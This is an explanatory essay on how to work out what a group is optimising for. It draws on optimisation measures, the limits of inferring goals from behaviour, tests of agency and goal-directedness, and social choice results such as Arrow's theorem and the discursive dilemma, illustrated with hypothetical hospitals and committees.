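# What a group is optimising for: evolution, designed groups and human organisations

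## Optimisation processes and the goals attributed to them

An optimisation process reliably produces outcomes that rank high in some ordering, more often than chance would. Packing a suitcase is an example, since clothes thrown in at random would almost never fit well enough for the lid to close. Most writers count natural selection as another, and the description also seems to fit an ant colony gathering food, a market or a company working to a budget. The objective, or goal, of the process is the quantity it increases or the ordering in which its outcomes rank high. One can ask the person packing the suitcase what the goal is, but one cannot ask evolution. One can also ask the people in a company, though they may disagree, and what the company does may fit none of their answers.

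This problem arises in several disciplines. Biologists ask whether an insect colony's habits serve the whole colony or only some of its members. Economists ask whether the firms that survive are the ones that maximise profit. Students of organisations face the problem when an agency drifts away from the law that created it. Attempts at a general definition of optimisation come largely from agent foundations, a small field that tries to define agents and goals mathematically. Dovetail, a research group in the field, acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition has been accepted and that people mostly feel they know optimisation when they see it.

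### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed a way to measure optimisation numerically. His essay *Optimization* (2008) starts with a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the car's atoms would be a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always produce a car without a working air conditioner. Although faster, safer and more economical designs exist, the Corolla belongs to a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky's number expresses the size of that fraction.

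The calculation, which he set out more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better and a weight for each outcome. Where the outcomes are finite in number and equally weighted, one can just count them:

optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and the process brings about the fourth best. Four outcomes, including the one achieved, are at least that good, which is 1/256 of the total. Since 256 is 2⁸, the process scores 8 bits. Each further bit halves this fraction, so at 20 bits only about one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved.

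If the ordering is reversed and nothing else changes, the same outcome is fourth from the bottom, 1,021 of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good, and the score drops to about 0.004 bits, even though the process did exactly the same thing. The ordering is an assumption of the calculation, so it cannot also be a finding. Alex Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) explicitly treats the criterion as an "input parameter". Altair adds that the ordering need not be anybody's preference. For a probe rolling into a crater, it is enough to rank lower positions above higher ones.

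A third ordering, which puts the outcome that actually occurred at the very top, makes the difficulty worse. It gives a score of 10 bits, the most that 1,024 equally weighted outcomes allow, and one can construct such an ordering for any outcome. Altair's companion draft, *Detecting optimization* (2023), compares the puzzle to coin flips. Twenty heads in a row is exactly as improbable on a fair coin as any other particular sequence of twenty flips. It still persuades us that the coin is odd, because "this coin always lands heads" is a simple hypothesis with some initial plausibility, while "this coin was bound to produce this particular jumble" has next to none. By the same reasoning, a simple ordering deserves more belief than one drawn up after the event to fit it. Yudkowsky's requirement is similar. Attributing a goal must improve one's predictions, or shorten one's description of events,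 by enough to outweigh the added length of stating the goal. On either approach, one has to choose the ordering before counting the bits.

The ordering must also contain no cycles. In Yudkowsky's example from genetics, version A of a gene can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. A population going through this cycle keeps changing, but we cannot say it is moving up an ordering. A committee's votes can cycle in the same way.

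The result also depends on the weights, which describe how likely each outcome would have been without the process. If the four best outcomes would have come about half the time anyway, reaching one of them counts as 1 bit, not 8. In Altair's crater example, probes that land far apart and roll together surprise an observer who cannot see the ground through cloud, but not one who has a map of the craters. Altair accepts that there may be no single right baseline, and offers a second quantity, the difference in bits between two states. A process that moves things from the 512th best outcome (1 bit) to the fourth best (8 bits) has added 7 bits. This difference is often the more useful figure for groups, because they inherit so much. For example, a school in a rich town starts high on most orderings of schools.

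A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that the score measures how surprising a result at least this good would be if no optimisation were happening. I think this objection is sound.

That surprise counts as evidence only when compared with what we would expect from an optimiser. If any optimiser in the situation would have reached at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though luck would rarely produce that result. The same applies to a lavishly funded organisation that beats chance by only a little.

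### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts from how a system moves rather than from how it ends up, as Yudkowsky does. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so if disturbed on the way.

His example of a group is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, beds, materials, a blueprint, and suitable instructions and incentives. Left alone, the contents of the chamber move towards a state that includes a house matching the blueprint. If someone creeps in at night, knocks down a wall and moves the timber about, the crew repairs the damage the next day. But a disturbance that killed the workers would end this tendency for good. Billiard balls in motion do not count as an optimising system, because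 nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it in. A capped bottle does not count either, because although the cap keeps the water in a small region, nothing brings back a drop that gets out.

The definition needs no preference ordering. It suggests an experiment in which one starts the system from different places, disturbs it, and watches where it goes. The disturbances one tries limit what the experiment can show. If the crew gets its wages whenever it finishes a house, knocking down walls will not show whether the system tends towards houses or towards paid workers, but stopping the wages might.

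Flint also declines to divide every system into a part that optimises and a part that it works on. A person could not earn money without a liver, yet it would be strange to call the liver an optimiser of bank balances, and he thinks there is often no answer to which organ is "doing" the optimising. The same may be true of which department is responsible for what a ministry tends to bring about. Systems also differ in how easily they can be given a new target. The crew will build a different house if it is given a different blueprint. No such small change would give a ball in a valley a new target, and making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genetic code in all its cells.

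In a later review posted beneath Flint's essay, the reviewer points out that the definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor in the mathematics of changing systems, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, because a system still inside the basin will head for the target anyway. The reviewer also objects that a target set is all or nothing, while Yudkowsky's ordering has degrees. This second objection matters more for groups. Flint runs into the problem with his example of a person earning money, where no bank balance counts as reaching the target, so he resorts to a continuous gradient. Many organisations look more like that example than like the building of a house, which has a definite end.

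### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), argued that people use the word optimisation for two activities they should distinguish. The first, selection, compares many candidates. His standard example is simulated annealing, a computer method that tries and scores one possible solution after another, then outputs a single choice. Trying a bad candidate only wastes time. The second, control, means steering along a single course, as a heat-seeking missile does using its sensors. Each turn the missile makes changes which turns remain possible, and it cannot go back to try another path.

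Natural selection is on the selection side because organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the effect compounds over many generations. A managed firm is more like the missile. Its managers read the sales figures and change a price or close a branch, but they cannot run the same year twice under two strategies and keep the better one.

In a clear case of selection, one can inspect the candidates and the scoring rule, and compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. A controller's alternatives never happened, so an analyst has to construct them. The controller's mechanism also need not contain an explicit objective. One can score a controller against any number of objectives, and Demski thinks none of them is the correct one to measure. To say how strongly a firm is optimising, an analyst must therefore supply both a ranking of outcomes and a guess about how the firm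 would have fared if its managers had been idle.

Evolution is a less tidy case of selection than simulated annealing because no one wrote down its scoring rule. In an old forum discussion of this problem, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one participant objected that rising world production does not show that the world economy is optimising production, which is just a story fitted to the trend. Another agreed, and said that the objection applies equally to natural selection, where biologists infer fitness by counting surviving offspring, and to rational choice, where economists infer preferences from people's choices. He did not think the objection was fatal, because fitness figures from earlier generations can still predict what happens in the next, which a story fitted to the past cannot do.

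Most groups involve both activities. Managers compare plans on paper before they commit to one, which is selection inside a controller. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on nested levels of optimisation, describes large companies that routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables for vehicle fleets and data centres. The chosen plan can still fail if the model behind it is wrong. Meanwhile, competition removes some firms and leaves others, which is selection among controllers. The criterion by which firms survive can differ from the aims of their managers, as the forum essay *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* discusses for selection processes in general. For example, in a trade where only firms that cover their costs survive, one firm's managers may still want above all to be the largest.

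Demski offers no formal test for the distinction, and he ends by wondering whether it sorts kinds of analysis better than kinds of object. Using it to sort kinds of analysis seems safer. For example, the same firm can be analysed as a controller when one asks how it responds to a bad quarter, and as a candidate for selection when one asks why it has survived for fifty years.

### Four meanings of a group's goal

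"What a group is optimising for" can mean any of four things. The stated goal is the aim that the founders announced or wrote into a charter, law or mission statement. The members' own aims are what the people in the group want, for it or for themselves. The selection criterion is the property that determined which groups of this kind survived or were copied, whether or not anybody pursued it. The outcome that the group's conduct steers towards is, roughly in Flint's sense, the state it returns to after a disturbance. Some people would reserve the word "purpose" for this outcome, under the disputed slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does.

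A group's stated goal can be very different from what it is optimising for. In a hypothetical example, a religious order founds a hospital whose stated goal, set by its charter, is to treat the sick poor of the district free of charge.

The people who work at the hospital want different things. The surgeons want to perform difficult operations. The nurses want to look after the patients in front of them and get home on time. The director wants a post at a bigger hospital.

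Twelve hospitals once served the region. Over thirty years the health ministry closed every one that ran a deficit for three years in a row, and five remain. This process selected for hospitals that covered their costs. This hospital did so largely because the order had left it a row of shops, which hardly anyone on the wards knows about, and the rents made up its shortfall each year.

The ministry also publishes the name of any hospital whose patients wait more than twelve weeks for a planned operation. Over ten years, an influenza epidemic, a strike and a flooded operating theatre each pushed the wait past that limit. Each time, the director moved staff and cancelled clinics until the wait was a few days under twelve weeks, and then stopped. Over the same period the share of poor patients fell from a half to a fifth, and nobody moved any staff in response. Judging by what the hospital restores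 after a disturbance, it steers towards a wait of just under twelve weeks.

The director's ambition explains the hospital's goal but is not the same as it. The director cares about the twelve weeks only because a place on the ministry's list would spoil the next job application. If the ministry began to publish infection rates instead, the hospital would probably start steering towards low infection rates, even though the director still wanted the same thing.

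Yudkowsky's measure scores an outcome against a given ranking, so it can't be used to choose among the four meanings. If the hospital's possible years are ranked by how well they keep the wait under the limit, the actual year might score 8 bits. If they are ranked by the number of poor patients treated, it might score less than one, and both results would be correct. Each meaning also requires different evidence. The stated goal is in the charter, and staff can be interviewed about their own goals, though they may not be candid. The selection criterion can't be identified from the surviving hospitals alone, so the accounts of the seven that closed are needed too. The evidence for steering is how the hospital responded in the weeks after the strike and the flood. Rewriting the charter would change the stated goal and quite possibly nothing else, but if a ministry clerk lowered the waiting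 limit from twelve to ten, nurses would be moving between wards within the month.

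## What outcomes and behaviour can prove about a goal

### Beer's maxim and the dispute over it

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. He coined the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does", abbreviated as POSIWID. In a speech that the programmer Nelhage quotes, Beer said the maxim stands for "bald fact", which he thought a better starting point than "the familiar attributions of good intention". A reader's comment in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* describes a consultant in Beer's position, whose clients' systems kept failing at their stated purposes while managers defended the systems by repeating those purposes.

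On this reading, the maxim is advice about evidence, namely to look at what an office does before reading its mission statement. On a stronger reading, results prove intent. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that a system's designers built it to produce exactly the results it produces. Nelhage thinks people often misunderstand each other because some are describing behaviour while others are inferring motives.

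Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, mostly with examples. A cancer hospital aims to cure as many patients as it can, but it cures only about two-thirds of them because cancer is hard to cure. New York's buses emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide, but the city runs them to move people, and the gas is a side effect. Outcomes can therefore fall short of a goal or include effects that nobody intended. Alexander also makes a joking but decent argument about war. Every two-sided war that doesn't end in stalemate has a loser, so the maxim, taken literally, implies that half the armies in such wars exist in order to lose.

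Many readers replied that they had meant something narrower. They meant that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, the people who could change it may care more about something else that it does well. Alexander agreed on Astral Codex Ten that one should consider this explanation, but he objected to treating it as the only one, because the task may simply be hard.

Reddy argues in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does* that outcomes are a good guide to purpose where a different structure would have produced different outcomes. A civil service that rewards caution could stop rewarding it, so its slowness is some evidence of its purpose. Defeat by a powerful enemy isn't evidence of an army's purpose if the army couldn't have won by reorganising.

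Under Reddy's condition, a failure is evidence of another goal only if someone knew of a workable remedy and passed it up, which is hard to check. Even that isn't enough when different people pass up different remedies. Alexander lists six causes of high house prices, including suburban residents who like quiet streets, environmentalists who want to protect empty land, and campaigners against gentrification. Each group blocks some building for its own reasons, but most of them don't want expensive housing, so the failure can last for decades without being anyone's aim.

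Alexander's strongest argument is that a goal can still be the best guide to what a group will do, even if the group hardly ever achieves it. Iran's intelligence service repeatedly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we assume that the service's purpose is to keep them out, we can expect it to question security staff and try to intercept Israeli messages. Without that assumption, we have no idea what it will do next.

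Beer was right that a stated goal deserves no credit until conduct supports it. In the Iranian case conduct does support it, because the service's efforts fit the goal even though the results don't. Alexander was right that we can't tell an aim from an obstacle or a side effect by results alone. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "purpose", which Reddy keeps for what a system reliably produces and Alexander uses as a synonym for "goal".

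### Why conduct alone fits every objective

Without some further assumption, even a complete record of a group's efforts and results would not narrow down its goal at all.

Everything maximises some objective, so saying that a group "maximises something" tells us nothing. For example, any hospital perfectly maximises a constant objective, one that gives every outcome the same value, because nothing else it could have done would have scored higher. This is true even if its managers make decisions by rolling dice. An objective constructed afterwards to rank whatever happened highest isn't constant, but it is no more useful.

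Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They had in mind a machine trying to learn what a person wants, but nothing in the proof depends on the chooser being a person, so it covers firms and ministries too. It uses three objects:

- The policy, π, is the complete list of what the chooser does in every situation.
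- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. All the chooser's skill, habits and biases are in the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann explain an agent's behaviour with a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function that represents the agent's goal and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits if p(R) = π, the agent's actual policy. They assume the observer already knows all of π, so watching for longer can't help the observer choose between pairs that fit.

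If we can assume any planner, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. A hospital's conduct is then compatible with a reward for healing people, for making money or for anything else.

That planner looks like a cheat, and one might hope to escape by insisting on planners that respond to their reward. But every planner p has a reversed twin, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give the twin the reward −R, and the two minus signs cancel:

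(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If a planner p perfectly maximises its reward, −p perfectly minimises it. For example, one hospital might perfectly maximise the number of lives it saves. Another might have the opposite goal, with deaths as its reward, but a planner that always picks the action with the lowest score. The two hospitals would behave identically in every situation, so their records would be the same.

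When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, because running the planner on the reward produces π. Some worthless pairs are barely more complex than π. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines the made-to-order reward, which gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. A preference for simplicity therefore favours these pairs, or at least cannot rule them out. It also doesn't separate the true pair from its reversed version, since reversing both parts adds only a few characters to the program.

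The result requires a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is more complex than the worthless ones, because real planners have intricate biases. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details, just as a full account of a ministry would have to include which of its committees underestimates building costs, and by how much.

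They conclude that inferring a goal from behaviour requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't come from the observations alone. People rely on them constantly when judging each other, usually without noticing.

Even with inside information, we need assumptions to infer a goal. Alexander points out that when the Biden administration stopped Nvidia from selling advanced chips to China, the act by itself was compatible with a wish to spare Chinese buyers an inferior product. We rule this out by looking at what officials said, who lobbied them and what policymakers were thinking at the time. But statements and memos are also behaviour, so they are already part of π. To learn anything from them, we have to assume that officials usually mean what they write to one another.

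### A closed emergency department

Suppose a town's only hospital closes its emergency department. The department was losing money, and the hospital had three fewer doctors than its licence required. At least three explanations fit these facts.

- **Skilled pursuit of revenue.** The managers wanted the rooms for planned operations, which earn more, and the shortage of doctors gave them an excuse.
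- **Unskilled pursuit of access.** The managers wanted more people to get treatment and expected walk-in clinics to achieve this. They were wrong.
- **A binding constraint.** The managers wanted to keep the department open and could not find three more doctors.

The health ministry could test these explanations by making changes one at a time and seeing which one leads to a reopening. It first lends the hospital three doctors. If the shortage was the real reason, the department should reopen within weeks. If it stays shut, the ministry sends the managers figures showing that fewer townspeople are getting treatment than before. Managers who had been trying to widen access should then reverse their decision, even at a loss. If they don't, the ministry raises the fee for emergency patients until those patients bring in more than the planned operations do. A reopening at that point suggests that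 the managers were aiming for revenue. The fee has to come last, because managers who cared about access might also reopen for the extra money and spend it on clinics.

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed twin passes this test too. Managers who wanted to lose money but always misjudged which choice would lose it would reopen at exactly the same time as managers who wanted revenue. To rule them out, we have to assume that managers with accurate figures and the freedom to act tend to get what they want rather than its opposite. Observing the hospital cannot establish that assumption, though few people would dispute it.

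The case also shows a gap in the argument that an uncorrected failure reveals another goal. Until the ministry acts, all three explanations predict that the department will stay shut. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related complaint about revealed preference, economists' practice of inferring what people value from what they choose. Missing an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to miss it.

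### Agents, devices and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that ascribing goals to a system is justified where it helps to predict the system's behaviour. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up instead. Dennett's rule is attractive for ant colonies and ministries because we can apply it without finding a goal written down inside them.

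*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we need Newton's laws to explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A mechanical description of a computer that plays a board game well may be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

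They then turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device model maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent model specifies a goal and predicts that the system will take one of the best actions for that goal at some steady rate, and otherwise err at random. If both kinds of model start with even odds, then

probability that the system is an agent = G ÷ (G + D)

where G is the average probability that the agent models gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the average for the device models. Each average gives more weight to models that seemed more plausible beforehand. If G is 0.02 and D is 0.005, for example, the probability of an agent is 0.8.

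In their test world, a triangle moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent model assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. A device model uses a table to determine the triangle's next move from its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, and one such table makes it follow the walls. They also allow for the triangle changing its goal halfway, but give this a lower probability. It would make sense to allow for a similar change of goal in a hospital that has changed directors.

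To take an average, someone has to decide which models to include and how plausible each was at the start. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative to the observer. The rule that agents err only at random is also a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and an organisation that consistently overlooked the same kind of information would break it.

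### Whether conduct would change if its effects changed

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. It might count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, even though the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

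They illustrate the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares in a row. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts going left. Its behaviour depends on where the cheese is, which is evidence that it is trying to get the cheese.

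The method can also distinguish what an agent values as an end from what it values only as a means. The experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and its chance of getting the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Likewise, the hospital director who kept waits under twelve weeks only for their career would stop moving staff if the ministry no longer published names.

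A thermostat fails the test because, if an engineer rewires the heater to cool the room, it still switches the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. The same seems true of organisations. A clerk who follows a rule from 1985 may not adapt to any change, while the board that could rewrite the rule does.

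The test's conclusions depend on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues concede that if the real goal is missing from the model, the method will label whatever leads directly to it as the goal. An analyst who left out the director's career would conclude that the hospital valued short waits for their own sake. The formal guarantees also assume that agents respond in the best possible way to every change they know of, which few organisations do. Deciding whether a group is a single agent requires other tests, because the method merges separate agents that share a goal into one, a fault that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct.

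### A measure of goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and they went back to Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal should improve prediction. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictors of a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a particular objective, U. The other guesses at random. For a policy π,

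MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

D stands for each decision in turn, Pa_D for the information available when it is made, and n_D for the number of options. E_π is an average over what the system actually does. The set Π_U contains the model policies. For every average level of U that a chooser could reach, from the worst to the best, it includes the most random policy that reaches it, so the set covers policies that pursue the objective badly as well as those that pursue it perfectly. The formula takes the score of the model policy that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and subtracts the score of random guessing.

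For example, a mouse can go left or right, sees where the cheese is, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random has a goal-directedness of zero. Any system also has zero goal-directedness towards something it can't affect.

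A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than chance. This would give the expected answer for the mouse, but it requires another normative assumption, that a system which reliably gets less of something isn't trying to get more of it.

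One of their experiments shows how the score changes when a goal is easier to reach. They took a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge and computed the best policy for reaching a goal area of one, two, three or four squares. The score with respect to that goal was 37.8 for one square, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. Reaching a large target is weak evidence of aiming at it, much as Yudkowsky's measure gives few bits to an outcome when most other possible outcomes are at least as good. When the program could search for the objective that fitted best, the four-square policy scored about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true goal did, even though the policy was optimal for that goal.

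Nobody can calculate MEG for a real organisation from records alone. The analyst has to be able to run alternative policies in the same surroundings and see what happens, which is easy in a grid world but impossible for a hospital. Statistical estimates from recorded decisions can use only the changes that happened to occur. The score also applies only to the conditions under which the analyst observed the system. For example, a goal that predicts a charity's conduct well while donations are rising may predict it badly when they fall.

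### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their view, the score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their cases concern lack of opportunity. If the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random works as well as any other way of getting cheese, so the mouse scores zero however much it wants some. This is a real limit, but MacDermott and colleagues had already said that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean a lack of the goal. Putting cheese in the grid would give the mouse a chance to show the goal. Similarly, a hospital with no spare money can't show whether it would spend such money on the poor, and a grant would help to find out.

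Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is more fundamental. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or an end to its hunger, or to stop another mouse from eating. One can always divide a goal further. But many of these versions imply different behaviour, which an experimenter can test by swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first. If two versions imply the same behaviour in every expected situation, choosing between them does not change the forecast, although it might still matter to someone assigning blame.

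The observer also has less freedom than the paper's title suggests. Once two analysts have agreed on the options, the outcomes and the rival models, they can't choose the score, and either can check the other's arithmetic. If they disagree about which variables to include, they can often find a change for which their models predict different behaviour. Two people who disagreed about the emergency department, for example, could wait to see what happened when the three doctors arrived. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as practical tools, provided that the assumptions are explicit and the setting is suitable.

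Their objection about several agents is harder to answer, and it matters most for groups. MacDermott's measure assumes a single chooser whose surroundings don't plan around it. When two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In a hospital, the surgeons plan around the director, who plans around the ministry. An analyst can score the whole hospital as one chooser, but the score will depend on where the analyst drew the boundary. The twelve-week limit is a condition the hospital adapts to if the ministry is outside the boundary, but if the ministry is inside, the limit is one of the system's own choices and the analyst has to explain it too.

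## How members' aims combine into a group's choices

A hospital may have no ranking of outcomes to pursue, even if everybody in it has clear aims and pursues them sensibly. An analyst who scores the whole hospital as one chooser assumes that it has such a ranking. When a group does have a ranking, it may differ from every member's.

### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Suppose three governors of a hospital must spend a legacy on an ambulance, new beds or a clinic. From best to worst, they rank the options as follows:

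- Governor 1: ambulance, beds, clinic
- Governor 2: beds, clinic, ambulance
- Governor 3: clinic, ambulance, beds

Governors 1 and 3 prefer the ambulance to the beds, 1 and 2 prefer the beds to the clinic, and 2 and 3 prefer the clinic to the ambulance. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each governor ranks the three options consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

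The board can still reach a decision, but the result depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts the ambulance against the beds first, the ambulance wins and then loses to the clinic. If the first vote is between the beds and the clinic, the ambulance wins overall, and if it is between the clinic and the ambulance, the beds do. The option the chair leaves out of the first vote wins each time, so anyone who applied revealed preference to the minutes would conclude that the board favoured that option.

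If each governor were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings without ties, 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in eighteen, would produce a cycle. Real governors don't pick their opinions at random, so this isn't an estimate for real boards.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other way of combining rankings would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that he wanted a method to meet:

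- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces an ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group's ordering always matches.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends on how the members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

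Arrow proved in 1951 that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options, so the problem shown by Condorcet's cycle is not limited to majority voting.

The last condition is the most disputed. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, always produces an ordering but violates this condition. Suppose three governors rank the options ambulance, beds, clinic, and the other two rank them beds, clinic, ambulance. The beds get 7 points and the ambulance 6. If those two governors then move the clinic to last place, the ambulance rises to 8 points and the beds stay at 7. The board now ranks the ambulance above the beds, although no governor has changed which of the two they prefer.

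It may be acceptable for a group's ranking of two options to depend on what else was on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gerry Mackie's objection that Arrow's "irrelevant" options are often relevant in the ordinary sense. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 American presidential election, so voters' opinions of him might reasonably affect how the electorate as a whole ranks Al Gore and George W. Bush. But if a group uses such a method, an analyst can't work out how it ranks two options without knowing what the other options were.

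A dictator in Arrow's sense needn't have any power. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, who adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member, so the group's preferences always match Zelig's. Someone who saw only the voting record might think he was in charge.

### Votes on reasons and votes on conclusions

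What a group does depends on its beliefs as well as its preferences, and majority voting can make its beliefs inconsistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. The three judges vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
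| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge has applied the law correctly, but a majority accepts each premise, and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

In another of their examples, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so every point has a two-to-one majority, but all three vote against buying the guard.

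List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. They consider a group that has to judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. They want the group's judgements to be complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts). They also set three conditions for the method of combining the members' judgements:

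- **Universal domain.** The method works for every combination of individual judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which views.
- **Systematicity.** The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

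No method meets these conditions and always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

The court example shows why. Two judges accept P (a valid contract), two accept Q (a breach), and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the court must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", the negation of "not both". That implies P, which the court has not accepted.

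List and Pettit explain in a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, that their theorem is related to Arrow's but neither is a trivial consequence of the other. A group can avoid the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions, for example by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion.

The inconsistency is harder to notice when the votes are months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose there is enough money for either promise alone, but keeping both would require cuts or borrowing, and every member opposes borrowing. One wing wants both promises and the cuts to pay for them. Another wants only the tax cut and a third only the defence spending, so neither sees a need for other cuts.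 If the wings are equal in size, the party votes for both promises and against the cuts. An outsider would conclude that the party was willing to borrow, though none of its members are.

### Committees with vetoes

Arrow required the group's ordering to be transitive for ties as well as strict preferences, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard required only strict preferences to be transitive and kept Arrow's other conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only methods that meet these weaker conditions are what Gibbard called "liberum veto oligarchies". In these, some set of people can impose any preference they all share, and each of them can block any preference that goes against their own.

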